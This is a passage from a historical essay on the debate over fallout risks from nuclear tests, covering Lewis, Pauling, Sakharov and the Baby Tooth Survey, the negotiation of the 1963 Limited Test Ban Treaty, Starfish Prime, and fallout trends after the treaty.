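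The report's larger gap was cancer, which it hardly discussed. The geneticists were thinking mainly of damage to future generations.

### Lewis's leukaemia figures

Lewis tried to fill this gap with data on people. In *Science* in May 1957, he compared leukaemia rates with radiation doses in four groups: survivors of the atomic bombs, patients given X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants given X-rays for an enlarged thymus, and American radiologists. Leukaemia suited the purpose because it is rare, so extra cases stand out. He concluded that if a million people each received one rad (about 1 R), roughly two more of them would develop leukaemia each year.

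When Lewis testified to Congress that June, a member asked how many Americans fallout would kill in this way. He assumed that it delivered 0.001 R a year and answered that there would eventually be about ten deaths a year, but only one to three at first, because the doses had not yet built up. One can reproduce his figure by supposing that 170 million people have each accumulated 30 years' fallout, or 0.03 R:

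170 million × 0.03 × 2 per million ≈ 10 a year

Lewis called this an "exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, but added that "it does correspond to somebody".

Lewis had only one small set of data for doses below 100 R, and fallout doses were thousands of times lower than that. Shields Warren, a former head of biology and medicine at the commission, told Congress that those results were not statistically significant, though Lewis later maintained that they were. Jacob Furth, the president of the American Association for Cancer Research, called the claim that every dose causes cancer "mere speculation" and said that all the experiments on leukaemia pointed to a threshold.

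Lewis's best evidence came from radiologists, who had received small doses over many years and seemed to develop leukaemia at about the same rate per rad as the bomb survivors. But estimates of their lifetime doses ranged from a few roentgens to 1,000, so their rate per rad is very uncertain.

In 1955 Lewis thought it unlikely that leukaemia risk rose in a straight line with radiation dose, but he changed his mind as he worked through the data. He did not claim to have proved the relationship, but he told Congress that, without better information, assuming a straight line was "the only prudent course". This was Szilard's kind of conservatism, applied to public health. Warren was conservative in the other sense and did not want to treat an unproved effect as established. Under questioning from Senator Clinton Anderson, however, he conceded that the official safe level for strontium-90 was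 also "an educated guess".

### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Caltech, took Lewis's estimate to a much larger audience. Before Lewis's paper appeared, Pauling told a meeting in Chicago that a British hydrogen bomb with five megatons of fission would cause 1,000 deaths from leukaemia. Willard Libby, by then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to ask Pauling how he had arrived at this number. Pauling cited Lewis's manuscript, which Libby's office already had. Lewis was reluctant to extend his estimate to the whole world.

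The best argument for Pauling's method is that the deaths it counts are just as real when each person's risk is small. If a government would not knowingly kill 1,000 people it could identify, it is hard to see why it should be free to kill 1,000 people it cannot identify. But Pauling reported the numbers with more confidence than Lewis had in them.

In May 1957 Pauling launched a petition for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks. According to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, it had 9,235 signatures when he presented it to the United Nations in January 1958. Caron gives a figure of 11,021, from 49 countries, which may include signatures added later.

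Pauling told President Eisenhower that scientists in the field were in "essentially unanimous agreement" on the general size of the effects. The signatures on the petition do not show this, because only about a third of the signatories were biologists and many physicists declined to sign, saying they did not know enough. The petition also called for control of nuclear weapons, which scientists could support whatever they thought about leukaemia. Beadle, who had encouraged Lewis to publish, objected that the signatories were presenting private opinions in the name of science.

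### The case for continuing the tests

Libby set out the commission's case in April 1957, in an open letter to Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor, who had just appealed for an end to testing. He called the risk from fallout "extremely small compared with other risks" that people everywhere accept. Living a mile above sea level, as people do in Denver, doubles the dose from cosmic rays, and some kinds of brick expose the people in a house to many times more radiation than fallout did. He argued that if radiation at these levels caused much cancer, there should be an epidemic of it in the mountains.

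The comparison is a good guide to how worried an individual should be, but the argument about Denver is weaker. Lewis's figures imply that the United States had roughly 10,000 cases of leukaemia a year, or about 30 in a city of half a million people. If every resident received an extra 1 R from living at high altitude, his rate would add one case a year. No one would notice so small an increase, so the lack of a visible epidemic in Denver could not refute him.

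Governments also choose to release fallout, but not natural radiation. People choose to move to Denver and get something in return. Schweitzer objected that tests serving the security of a few nations harmed the whole world.

Libby answered this with an argument from deterrence. He set the "small controlled risk" of testing against the "terrible risk" of abandoning the weapons that, in his view, kept the free world alive. If his premise is right, the benefit of testing can outweigh even a high estimate of the deaths from fallout. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and testing lowers the chance of such a war by 0.4 percentage points, it saves 400,000 lives on average, which is the top of the range in the worked estimate. But if testing speeds up the arms race and raises the chance of war by the same amount, it adds an average of 400,000 deaths to those from fallout, and nobody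 could measure either effect.

Beadle observed that people's views on fallout tended to follow their views on deterrence. Those who trusted nuclear weapons to prevent war were inclined to disregard the biological hazard, and those who feared an arms race were tempted to support their position with "arguments that sound scientific but are not". The commission had a particular reason to discount the hazard, since it was responsible for developing the bombs as well as protecting the public from them.

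Edward Teller gave a different reason to continue testing. He told Eisenhower that it would lead to "virtually clean weapons", powered almost entirely by fusion. If he was right, a ban would leave the dirtier designs in arsenals, and a future war would spread more fallout than one fought with clean weapons.

### Sakharov's victims per megaton

The most detailed reply to Teller was by Sakharov (1958), a designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, he argued that a clean bomb would still do great harm because its neutrons would turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. He calculated that fission releases one spare neutron for every 120 MeV of energy and fusion in a lithium bomb releases one for every 110 MeV, so replacing fission with fusion would barely change the amount of carbon-14.

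He needed to know how much radiation this carbon would deliver over the thousands of years it takes to decay. Tracing it through the air, the oceans and living things would have been very difficult, so he started from the known, steady rate at which cosmic rays produce carbon-14 and the measured radioactivity this gives the carbon in living things. From these he worked out how many decays each new atom would eventually contribute. He calculated that a one-megaton explosion would deliver a dose of 0.00075 R, spread over all the generations of the next 8,000 years or so.

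To get the number of victims, he assumed that the world's population would average 30 billion over that time, and that each roentgen would seriously harm three people in 10,000:

30 billion × 0.00075 × 0.0003 ≈ 6,700

Sakharov estimated 6,600 victims per megaton. Strontium and caesium added about half as much again, for a total of roughly 10,000. He thought that countries had exploded about 50 megatons so far, which meant 500,000 victims.

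Several of these inputs were close to guesses. Sakharov derived the risk of hereditary disease from work on mice, then tripled it to allow for cancer, weakened immunity and early ageing. He acknowledged that no experiment had shown the effect on immunity. He also put the tests so far at 50 megatons, when the total was about 95. Von Hippel finds that later research puts the cancer risk higher than Sakharov did and the future population lower, so the two errors roughly cancel.

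The half a million victims would also be spread across the world and over thousands of years. Von Hippel estimated that carbon-14 from 50 megatons would at first harm about 40 people a year worldwide. How much the total matters depends on whether a death in 3,000 years counts as much as one today, and on whether people will still die of the same cancers then. Sakharov's figures are also consistent with part of Teller's case. A perfectly clean bomb would avoid the strontium and caesium, which accounted for a third of the victims, the ones who would fall ill within two generations.

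Sakharov rejected the comparison with natural radiation. He wrote that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, and that this did not make war normal. He was most troubled that nobody could ever prove radiation had caused a particular death, so the crime could not be punished, and that future generations had no defence against it. His article attracted almost no attention in the West.

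UNSCEAR had members from both sides of the Cold War and could not settle whether a threshold existed. But it did not need an agreed number of deaths to conclude in 1958 that any step to reduce people's exposure would benefit their health, and in 1962 that a final end to nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

While the argument about deaths went on, a group in St. Louis, Missouri, set out to gather better evidence on exposure. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed an international collection of children's milk teeth. Bone constantly renews itself, but the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it takes up while forming, so a tooth records how much strontium-90 a child absorbed around the time of birth. Because children shed these teeth naturally and parents could choose to donate them, the collectors did not need the secrecy of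 Project Sunshine.

The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents, began the survey that December. Barry Commoner, a biologist who had helped Pauling draft the petition, was one of its organisers. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and dentists. Parents filled in details such as the child's date of birth and whether the child had been bottle-fed. Each donor received a button with the words "I gave my tooth to science".

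Dentists then examined the teeth, and the staff sorted them by tooth type and by the child's birth date, place and feeding. A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure accurately, so chemists crushed teeth from similar children together, dissolved the powder and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. A commercial laboratory in New Jersey did the early tests. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public by the Committee for Nuclear Information, reports a federal grant of $197,454 for a laboratory that opened at Washington University in St. Louis in 1961. The survey had collected about 320,000 teeth when it ended in 1970, according to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021).

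Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in November 1961. Her paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, drew on 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960 and showed that teeth and bones take up strontium-90 in the same proportion to calcium. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 had 0.188 picocuries per gram of calcium, and those from children born in late 1954 had 0.588. (A picocurie is a tiny unit of radioactivity, about two decays a minute.)

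Later accounts give several much larger increases, mostly because they compare different years.

| Increase | Children compared | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Born in late 1951 and late 1954 | Reiss's paper of 1961 |
| Sevenfold | Born in 1951 and 1957 | A 1963 paper by Harold Rosenthal, cited by Alvarez and Mangano |
| Thirtyfold | "Since 1951", reportedly announced in 1963 | Missouri Encyclopedia |
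| Fiftyfold | Born in 1950 and 1963 | Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland* |

The fiftyfold figure is roughly right for the whole period. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that strontium-90 in incisors peaked at 10.6 picocuries in children born in late 1963 and early 1964, 56 times Reiss's value for 1951. But the multiple depends heavily on the starting point, because the earliest levels were close to zero. Alvarez and Mangano give a range of 20 to 80 times for the same years.

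Nobody could have known the fiftyfold figure when governments signed the test ban treaty in August 1963. Children born that year were still babies, and the crowns of their teeth had not finished forming. They shed their incisors around 1970, at about age seven.

The thirtyfold figure is harder to explain because it would mean about 5.6 picocuries, and Rosenthal found an average of only 3.5 in St. Louis children born in 1958, who were just turning five in 1963. If the committee did announce a thirtyfold increase that year, it must have based the estimate on something other than shed incisors, perhaps milk or the bones of stillborn babies, which showed current levels much sooner. The incisors available before the treaty supported only the smaller increases.

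The survey measured exposure but not illness, and its organisers never managed the long-term health study they had wanted. Either side could therefore cite even the highest average found in the incisors. The commission's safe limit for the public, 100 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, was almost ten times higher. But Lewis had calculated that if all Americans carried the full limit in their bones, it would cause 500 to 1,000 cases of leukaemia. He assumed that cases rose in proportion to dose, so by his reckoning a tenth of the limit would cause 50 to 100.

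## 1958 to 1963: how the Limited Test Ban Treaty was reached

Scientists argued over how many people the fallout from nuclear tests would kill, but the diplomats who tried to end the tests spent far more of their time on seismology, because a small underground nuclear explosion is hard to distinguish from an earthquake.

Talks on a ban began in 1955, but for three years the Western powers refused to stop testing unless the Soviet Union also agreed to other arms control measures. President Eisenhower had been interested in a halt since at least May 1954, two months after the Castle Bravo test, partly for the sake of his country's reputation. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), which summarises 65 declassified American records, quotes him telling his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Senior Pentagon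 officials and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a halt because they thought testing kept the United States ahead.

In March 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that the United States could expect to lead the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. A few days later the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. Eisenhower declined at first, but he proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect violations of a ban.

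### What instruments could detect

The experts, from eight countries, met in Geneva in July and August 1958. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave and a pulse of radio energy, and leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. The sound of an underwater explosion carries a long way. The rock around an underground explosion holds in the debris and muffles everything except the shaking. Earthquakes also shake the ground, and weak ones are much more common than strong ones, so the smaller the explosion, the more earthquakes it could be confused with.

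The experts proposed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and 10 on ships. They estimated it could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some of the remaining tremors to look for signs of a test. The experts left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a visit was necessary.

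On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried through more tests before negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November. None of them then tested for almost three years.

In December 1958 US Air Force analysts studied the signals from recent American underground tests and concluded that explosions were harder to identify than the experts had estimated, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes of the relevant size. The White House's science advisers announced these findings in January. Soviet negotiators called them a diversion and refused to discuss them.

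The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists disputed the figure, and some of the Air Force's own scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that no one found the mistake until 1962. Ord complained that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the wartime ignition calculation, and the same complaint applies here. The mistake made cheating look easier than it was, which made it harder to agree on ending the tests that produced fallout, even though erring in that direction may have seemed safe.

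Albert Latter, a physicist at the Rand Corporation, raised another difficulty. A bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity would shake the ground much less, because the blast would press on the walls more gently. In theory this could reduce the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like half a kiloton. The physicist Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea for the government, calculated that hiding even 10 kilotons would require a hole of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere roughly 125 metres across. He thought the scheme impractical but could find no flaw in the theory. Bethe admitted that he had been wrong to assume such a cavity would make no difference.

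In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors a year as strong as a half-kiloton explosion, a figure based on the mistaken earthquake data. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". In April he had already proposed avoiding this problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, up to a height of 50 kilometres, and leaving the rest for later. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected this and held out for a complete ban.

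In February 1960 the United States offered to ban tests in the air, under water and at high altitude, along with underground tests that registered at least 4.75 on the seismic scale, or about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that all sides also temporarily stop smaller underground tests. By the spring, the main open questions were how long that pause would last and how many inspections each country would allow. The leaders were due to settle both at a summit in Paris in May. But on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

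### The number of inspections

The two sides came closest to agreement in early 1963. The numbers below, from Burr and Montford and the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, are inspections per year on Soviet territory.

| When | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
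| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, later 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number put forward | None |

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the threshold, which implied about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one test site. The chance would be 53 per cent with seven inspections and 27 per cent with three. If only one of the 100 were a secret test, the chances would fall to 20, 7 and 3 per cent.

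Real inspectors would have done better than chance at picking suspicious sites, because they could have used intelligence reports. But they might still have found nothing at the right site. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, rated an inspection's chance of success as "very small". The number of inspections mattered mainly as a deterrent, and there was no scientific way to determine how much risk of exposure would deter a government. Khrushchev had argued in 1959 that the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

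In 1962 Project Vela, an American research programme on detection, found that earlier estimates of the number of earthquakes had been too high. With fewer natural tremors to investigate, the Americans could check the same share of them with fewer inspections, so they lowered their demand. Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower in January 1961, privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five inspections. Soviet officials instead concluded from Vela that inspections were unnecessary.

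In December 1962 Khrushchev nevertheless offered two or three on-site inspections a year. He said he did so because the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would accept two to four. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him up. When the Americans then asked for eight to ten, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add "a single one".

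In the talks on a complete ban, the two governments were only two inspections apart, at five and three, but they also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams and which tremors would justify a visit. Burr and Montford think these problems would have prevented an agreement even if the two sides had settled on a number. Conservative senators also wanted a verification system with no gaps, which no scientist could offer.

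Khrushchev said that Western scientists wanted inspections to bring in spies. He was partly right, since Eisenhower had privately valued the chance to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also opposed inspections because inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attributes the failure to reach a complete ban in 1963 to this dispute over verifying underground tests.

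### The end of the moratorium

The pause in testing depended on promises that any of the three governments could withdraw. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although it did not. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later.

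American sound sensors picked up the explosion almost immediately, and analysts guessed its yield before data arrived from other kinds of instrument. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each side would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused. After the third Soviet test Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin, and later explained, "They had spit in our eye three times." The first of these tests, on 15 September, yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

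In November the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, and an open-ended halt to underground tests, all without inspections. The United States and Britain rejected the proposal because they could not verify the underground halt. The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962. The two superpowers carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

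### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. A first attempt on 20 June had failed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific*, the rocket broke up in flight and dropped radioactive debris on Johnston Island, its launch site.

Physicists expected Starfish to create a belt of radiation around the earth. The fission products from a bomb give off fast electrons, which the earth's magnetic field can trap. The trapped electrons bounce back and forth along the field lines and drift round the planet in about an hour, forming a belt. *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*, by the NASA physicist Hess, describes how three American explosions over the South Atlantic in 1958 had already created thin belts of this kind. Before Starfish, some European scientists warned that the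 bomb would seriously damage the earth's natural radiation belts. Most American physicists who worked on the subject thought it would mainly add new electrons, and later measurements of the natural belts' protons supported them.

The scientists were right about the mechanism, but National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that the new belt was stronger than they had predicted and lasted at least ten years. Electrons wore down satellites' solar cells. The British-American satellite Ariel stopped transmitting after about a week, which Hess finds consistent with the dose its cells received. Space Weather Archive's *Starfish Prime* (2022) quotes a scientist who recalls that Ariel was almost unusable after four days. Two American satellites, TRAAC and Transit 4B, failed in about a month.

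Telstar, a communications satellite that went into orbit the day after the explosion, had tougher solar cells and kept working until November. It received 100 times the radiation its builders expected, according to slides by NASA scientist Stassinopoulos (2015). Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime* counts at least six damaged satellites, one of them Soviet. The explosion also produced a radio pulse that put out hundreds of streetlights in Hawaii. Scientists had predicted a far weaker pulse.

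There is no good evidence that Starfish changed the terms of the treaty. The negotiators had already agreed in the spring of 1960 that a ban would cover outer space, and the draft that the United States and Britain presented seven weeks after Starfish also covered it. Burr and Montford do not mention the test in their history of the negotiations. The loss of satellites may still have made both governments happier to keep the clause on space.

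### From Cuba to Moscow

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. One would have banned all tests, with the number of inspections left blank. The other would have banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. In October the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but talks in January again broke down over inspections.

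Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev kept writing to one another in secret. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for easing the Cold War. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet government broadcast the whole speech in translation and allowed newspapers to print it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, essentially what he had turned down the previous August.

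Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev on 15 July. They first raised a complete ban, but Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of inspections. When they suggested safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat promising to leave the bacon alone. They agreed on the outline of a limited ban at the meeting, and the negotiators completed the text in ten days.

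Much of the remaining argument was about the terms for leaving the treaty. Kennedy needed a withdrawal clause to win over the Senate, mainly in case China began testing. Harriman proposed allowing a country to withdraw if nuclear explosions violated the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any mention of explosions, possibly because it would have seemed to refer to China, which was still formally a Soviet ally. They agreed on the vaguer phrase "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty".

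The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. A week later the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated it, gave their support on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds. The treaty took effect on 10 October.

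### The terms

Under Article I, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The ban includes explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because other countries could not tell them apart from weapons tests. The parties also must not help or encourage anyone else to carry out a banned explosion.

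The treaty allows underground explosions unless they cause radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. A test that leaks is therefore legal if the debris stays within that country's borders, even if it falls on people living there.

The treaty has no time limit. A country may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and no court or committee can overrule its judgement. Amendments need a majority of all parties, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so any of those three can block a change. The treaty sets up no inspections or international body, so each country monitors the others with its own instruments.

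### Why the governments agreed

In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* on 26 July, Kennedy (1963) argued that the treaty could reduce tension, fallout, the spread of nuclear weapons and the arms race. He was trying to win over the public and the Senate, so the speech is better evidence of what he thought would persuade them than of how much each reason mattered to him. The private records help to separate the motives.

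Campaigners favour fallout as the explanation for the treaty. Knox (2025), in *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that evidence such as the baby teeth turned the public against testing and so convinced leaders to sign. Kennedy did take up Pauling and Sakharov's argument, saying that cancers from fallout might seem few compared with those from natural causes, but that "the loss of even one human life" should concern everyone.

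In private, officials talked less about illness than about how testing looked. In 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In April 1962 Kennedy worried that someone might photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada. The public opinion that troubled them came largely from fear of fallout, so Lewis and Pauling could influence policy without convincing the government of their estimates. But public pressure had not stopped either superpower from resuming tests in 1961 and 1962, so it cannot explain why they agreed to a treaty in 1963.

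The treaty's terms do not prove that fallout was the main concern. Contained underground tests cause the least fallout and are also the hardest to detect, so a government worried only about fallout would have drawn up nearly the same treaty as one worried only about cheating. The history of the idea suggests that cheating was the greater concern. In January 1959 John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued for banning only atmospheric tests and continuing underground ones until the two sides had solved the problem of verification.

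The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis. The Option Space counts the treaty among the first responses to it. The crisis cannot explain the treaty's terms, because the West had offered much the same treaty two months earlier, in August 1962. It may explain why Khrushchev changed his mind, but his quarrel with China also grew worse in the more than eight months between the crisis and his speech in East Berlin.

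Both sides were concerned about China. In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the Chinese programme worried him most. He told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against it, but Khrushchev did not respond. For the Soviet Union, a treaty that most of the world signed would isolate China. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help to call Beijing "to account" when China tested its first bomb. Soviet leaders also wanted to prevent West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

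A limited ban was a weak way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since a new nuclear power could test underground. Analysts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that even a complete ban would be a major obstacle to proliferation, although they thought it would make other measures easier to agree on. Some of Kennedy's advisers had similar doubts about banning only atmospheric tests but thought it "worth a try".

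Burr and Montford cite historians who emphasize different reasons for the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit to the antinuclear movement. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement in Europe that kept West Germany from having its own bomb. These accounts are partly compatible, because Wittner's helps explain why governments kept returning to a test ban for eight years, and Trachtenberg's helps explain why the Soviet Union found one useful in 1963.

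The option of testing underground made a treaty much easier to accept, though it was not a reason to want one. In 1962 Defence Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States continue underground tests without worrying about Soviet cheating. After the treaty was agreed, McNamara told the West German chancellor that it would leave the United States with technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, pointed out that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other country. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race".

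Permission to keep testing underground was probably the decisive condition. The Joint Chiefs made it the first of their demands, and without their support Kennedy might well have lost the Senate vote. Because people feared fallout, atmospheric tests damaged a government's reputation, but the superpowers gave them up only when they could still develop new weapons without them.

### Too late for some dangers and early for others

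The treaty came late as protection against fallout, nine years after Castle Bravo and more than four years after Eisenhower first proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone. If Khrushchev had accepted that proposal, or Kennedy and Macmillan's offer of September 1961, and both sides had kept to it, most of the fallout from the 1961 and 1962 tests would have been avoided. Negotiators spent most of the intervening years arguing about underground tests, which produced little of the fallout that people everywhere continued to breathe and eat. One reason to hold out for a complete ban was that Macmillan and others feared that exempting underground tests would help more countries build bombs.

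The treaty was early in the sense that it came before proof of illness. Governments agreed to it while scientists still disagreed about whether very small doses of radiation did any harm. Kennedy told the public that the hazard was "not a statistical issue", so he did not have to choose between Lewis's estimate and the view that doses below a threshold were harmless.

The treaty also came when some dangers had barely begun to develop. Only four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Kennedy warned that others might join them and be less careful about fallout. The ban on nuclear explosions in space came after only a few had taken place and before people relied on satellites, although the Starfish test had already shown that one bomb could damage them.

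## 1963 to 2026: what the treaty changed and what it left alone

The yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963, the year the treaty took effect, although atmospheric testing had almost stopped by then. Most of the debris came from the explosions of 1961 and 1962 and was still sinking out of the stratosphere. UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* reconstructs the average dose in each year from the yields of the tests, a model of the atmosphere and measurements of strontium-90 on the ground.

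| Year | Average dose worldwide (microsieverts) | Strontium-90 reaching the ground (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 60 | 33 |
| 1960 | 19 | 16 |
| 1962 | 110 | 63 |
| 1963 | 113 | 108 |
| 1964 | 69 | 77 |
| 1965 | 45 | 42 |
| 1967 | 25 | 10 |
| 1970 | 22 | 12 |
| 1980 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 5.5 | Almost none |

A microsievert is a millionth of a sievert, and a petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays a second. Even the 1963 dose was about a twentieth of what people receive each year from natural sources.

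By 1967 the dose had fallen by more than three quarters and the strontium-90 reaching the ground by nine tenths. The dose had also dropped by two thirds between 1958 and 1960, when the three governments had promised to pause testing. Any halt to atmospheric explosions would have had this effect. The treaty made the halt last. The earlier pause broke down after less than three years, but none of the three governments has tested in the atmosphere since 1963.

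The ban could not remove fallout that had already landed. Strontium-90 on the ground in the northern hemisphere continued to build up until about 1966, and more than half of the peak amount remained in 1999. Food became cleaner much sooner, because plants had absorbed much of their strontium directly from fresh fallout. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) reports that strontium-90 in the St. Louis teeth declined sharply after the ban, in line with the trends in bones and milk.

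Carbon-14, by contrast, will irradiate people at a very low rate for thousands of years. Its yearly dose peaked at 7.7 microsieverts in 1964 and had fallen to a quarter of that by about 2000, though hardly any of the carbon-14 had decayed. The dose fell because the oceans and living things absorbed much of the excess from the air, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, diluted the rest. The average dose from atmospheric tests, added up over all years past and future, is about 3,490 microsieverts per person. People had received just under 1,000 of these by the end of 1999 and will receive 2,180 after the year 2200.

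By a rough estimate, the ban prevented 70,000 to 300,000 cancer deaths, if continued testing would have kept the annual dose at its 1963 level for another ten years. Each person would have received about 1,130 microsieverts in that time instead of about 290. For 3.5 billion people, the difference is 2.9 million sieverts, and the range of deaths follows from the cancer risks used earlier for von Hippel's figures. The estimate may be too high because the pace of testing in 1961 and 1962 was exceptional, but it also leaves out most of the later dose from carbon-14.

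### France and China

France and China never joined the treaty. France had exploded its first four bombs in the air over Algeria, and between 1966 and 1974 it exploded 46 more over atolls in French Polynesia. China set off its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 23 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. The yearly table in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists 461 atmospheric or underwater tests up to the end of 1963 and 69 afterwards, all French or Chinese.

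These 69 tests released about 31 megatons, or 7 per cent of the energy of all atmospheric explosions. They interrupted the decline in fallout, and the amount of strontium-90 reaching the ground rose slightly between 1967 and 1971.

People near the test sites could receive much higher doses than the world average. UNSCEAR estimates that a single French test in July 1974 gave 84,000 people on Tahiti an average of 800 microsieverts each, about seven times the world average for all of 1963. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025), a study for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid, reports that French military papers released in 2013 showed that fallout had reached Polynesians without their knowledge. France passed a compensation law in 2010, but only two of the 1,026 successful claims came from Algerians.

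Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests in 1973, and in 1974 France announced it would test only underground. The treaty did not bind France, but it had helped make atmospheric testing look like something other countries could reasonably object to.

There may also have been one secret test. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern ocean. The Arms Control Association leaves the flash out of its tally of tests because no government has officially called it a nuclear explosion, but cites strong evidence that Israel tested a bomb there with South African help. Both countries belonged to the 1963 treaty, so such a test would have clearly violated it.

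### The arms race underground

The treaty did not reduce the number of tests for long. The United States carried out 349 tests up to the end of 1963 and 683 afterwards, while the Soviet Union carried out 221 and then 494. Worldwide, there were 141 underground tests before 1964 and 1,387 from then on, according to Fedchenko's figures.

The explosions did become smaller. All underground tests together released about 90 megatons, compared with 440 for atmospheric ones, and the average atmospheric test was more than ten times as powerful as the average underground one. A bomb of many megatons is very hard to contain underground. This limited weapon designers, but by the 1960s they were more interested in compact warheads, which could be tested underground and were small enough to fit several on one missile.

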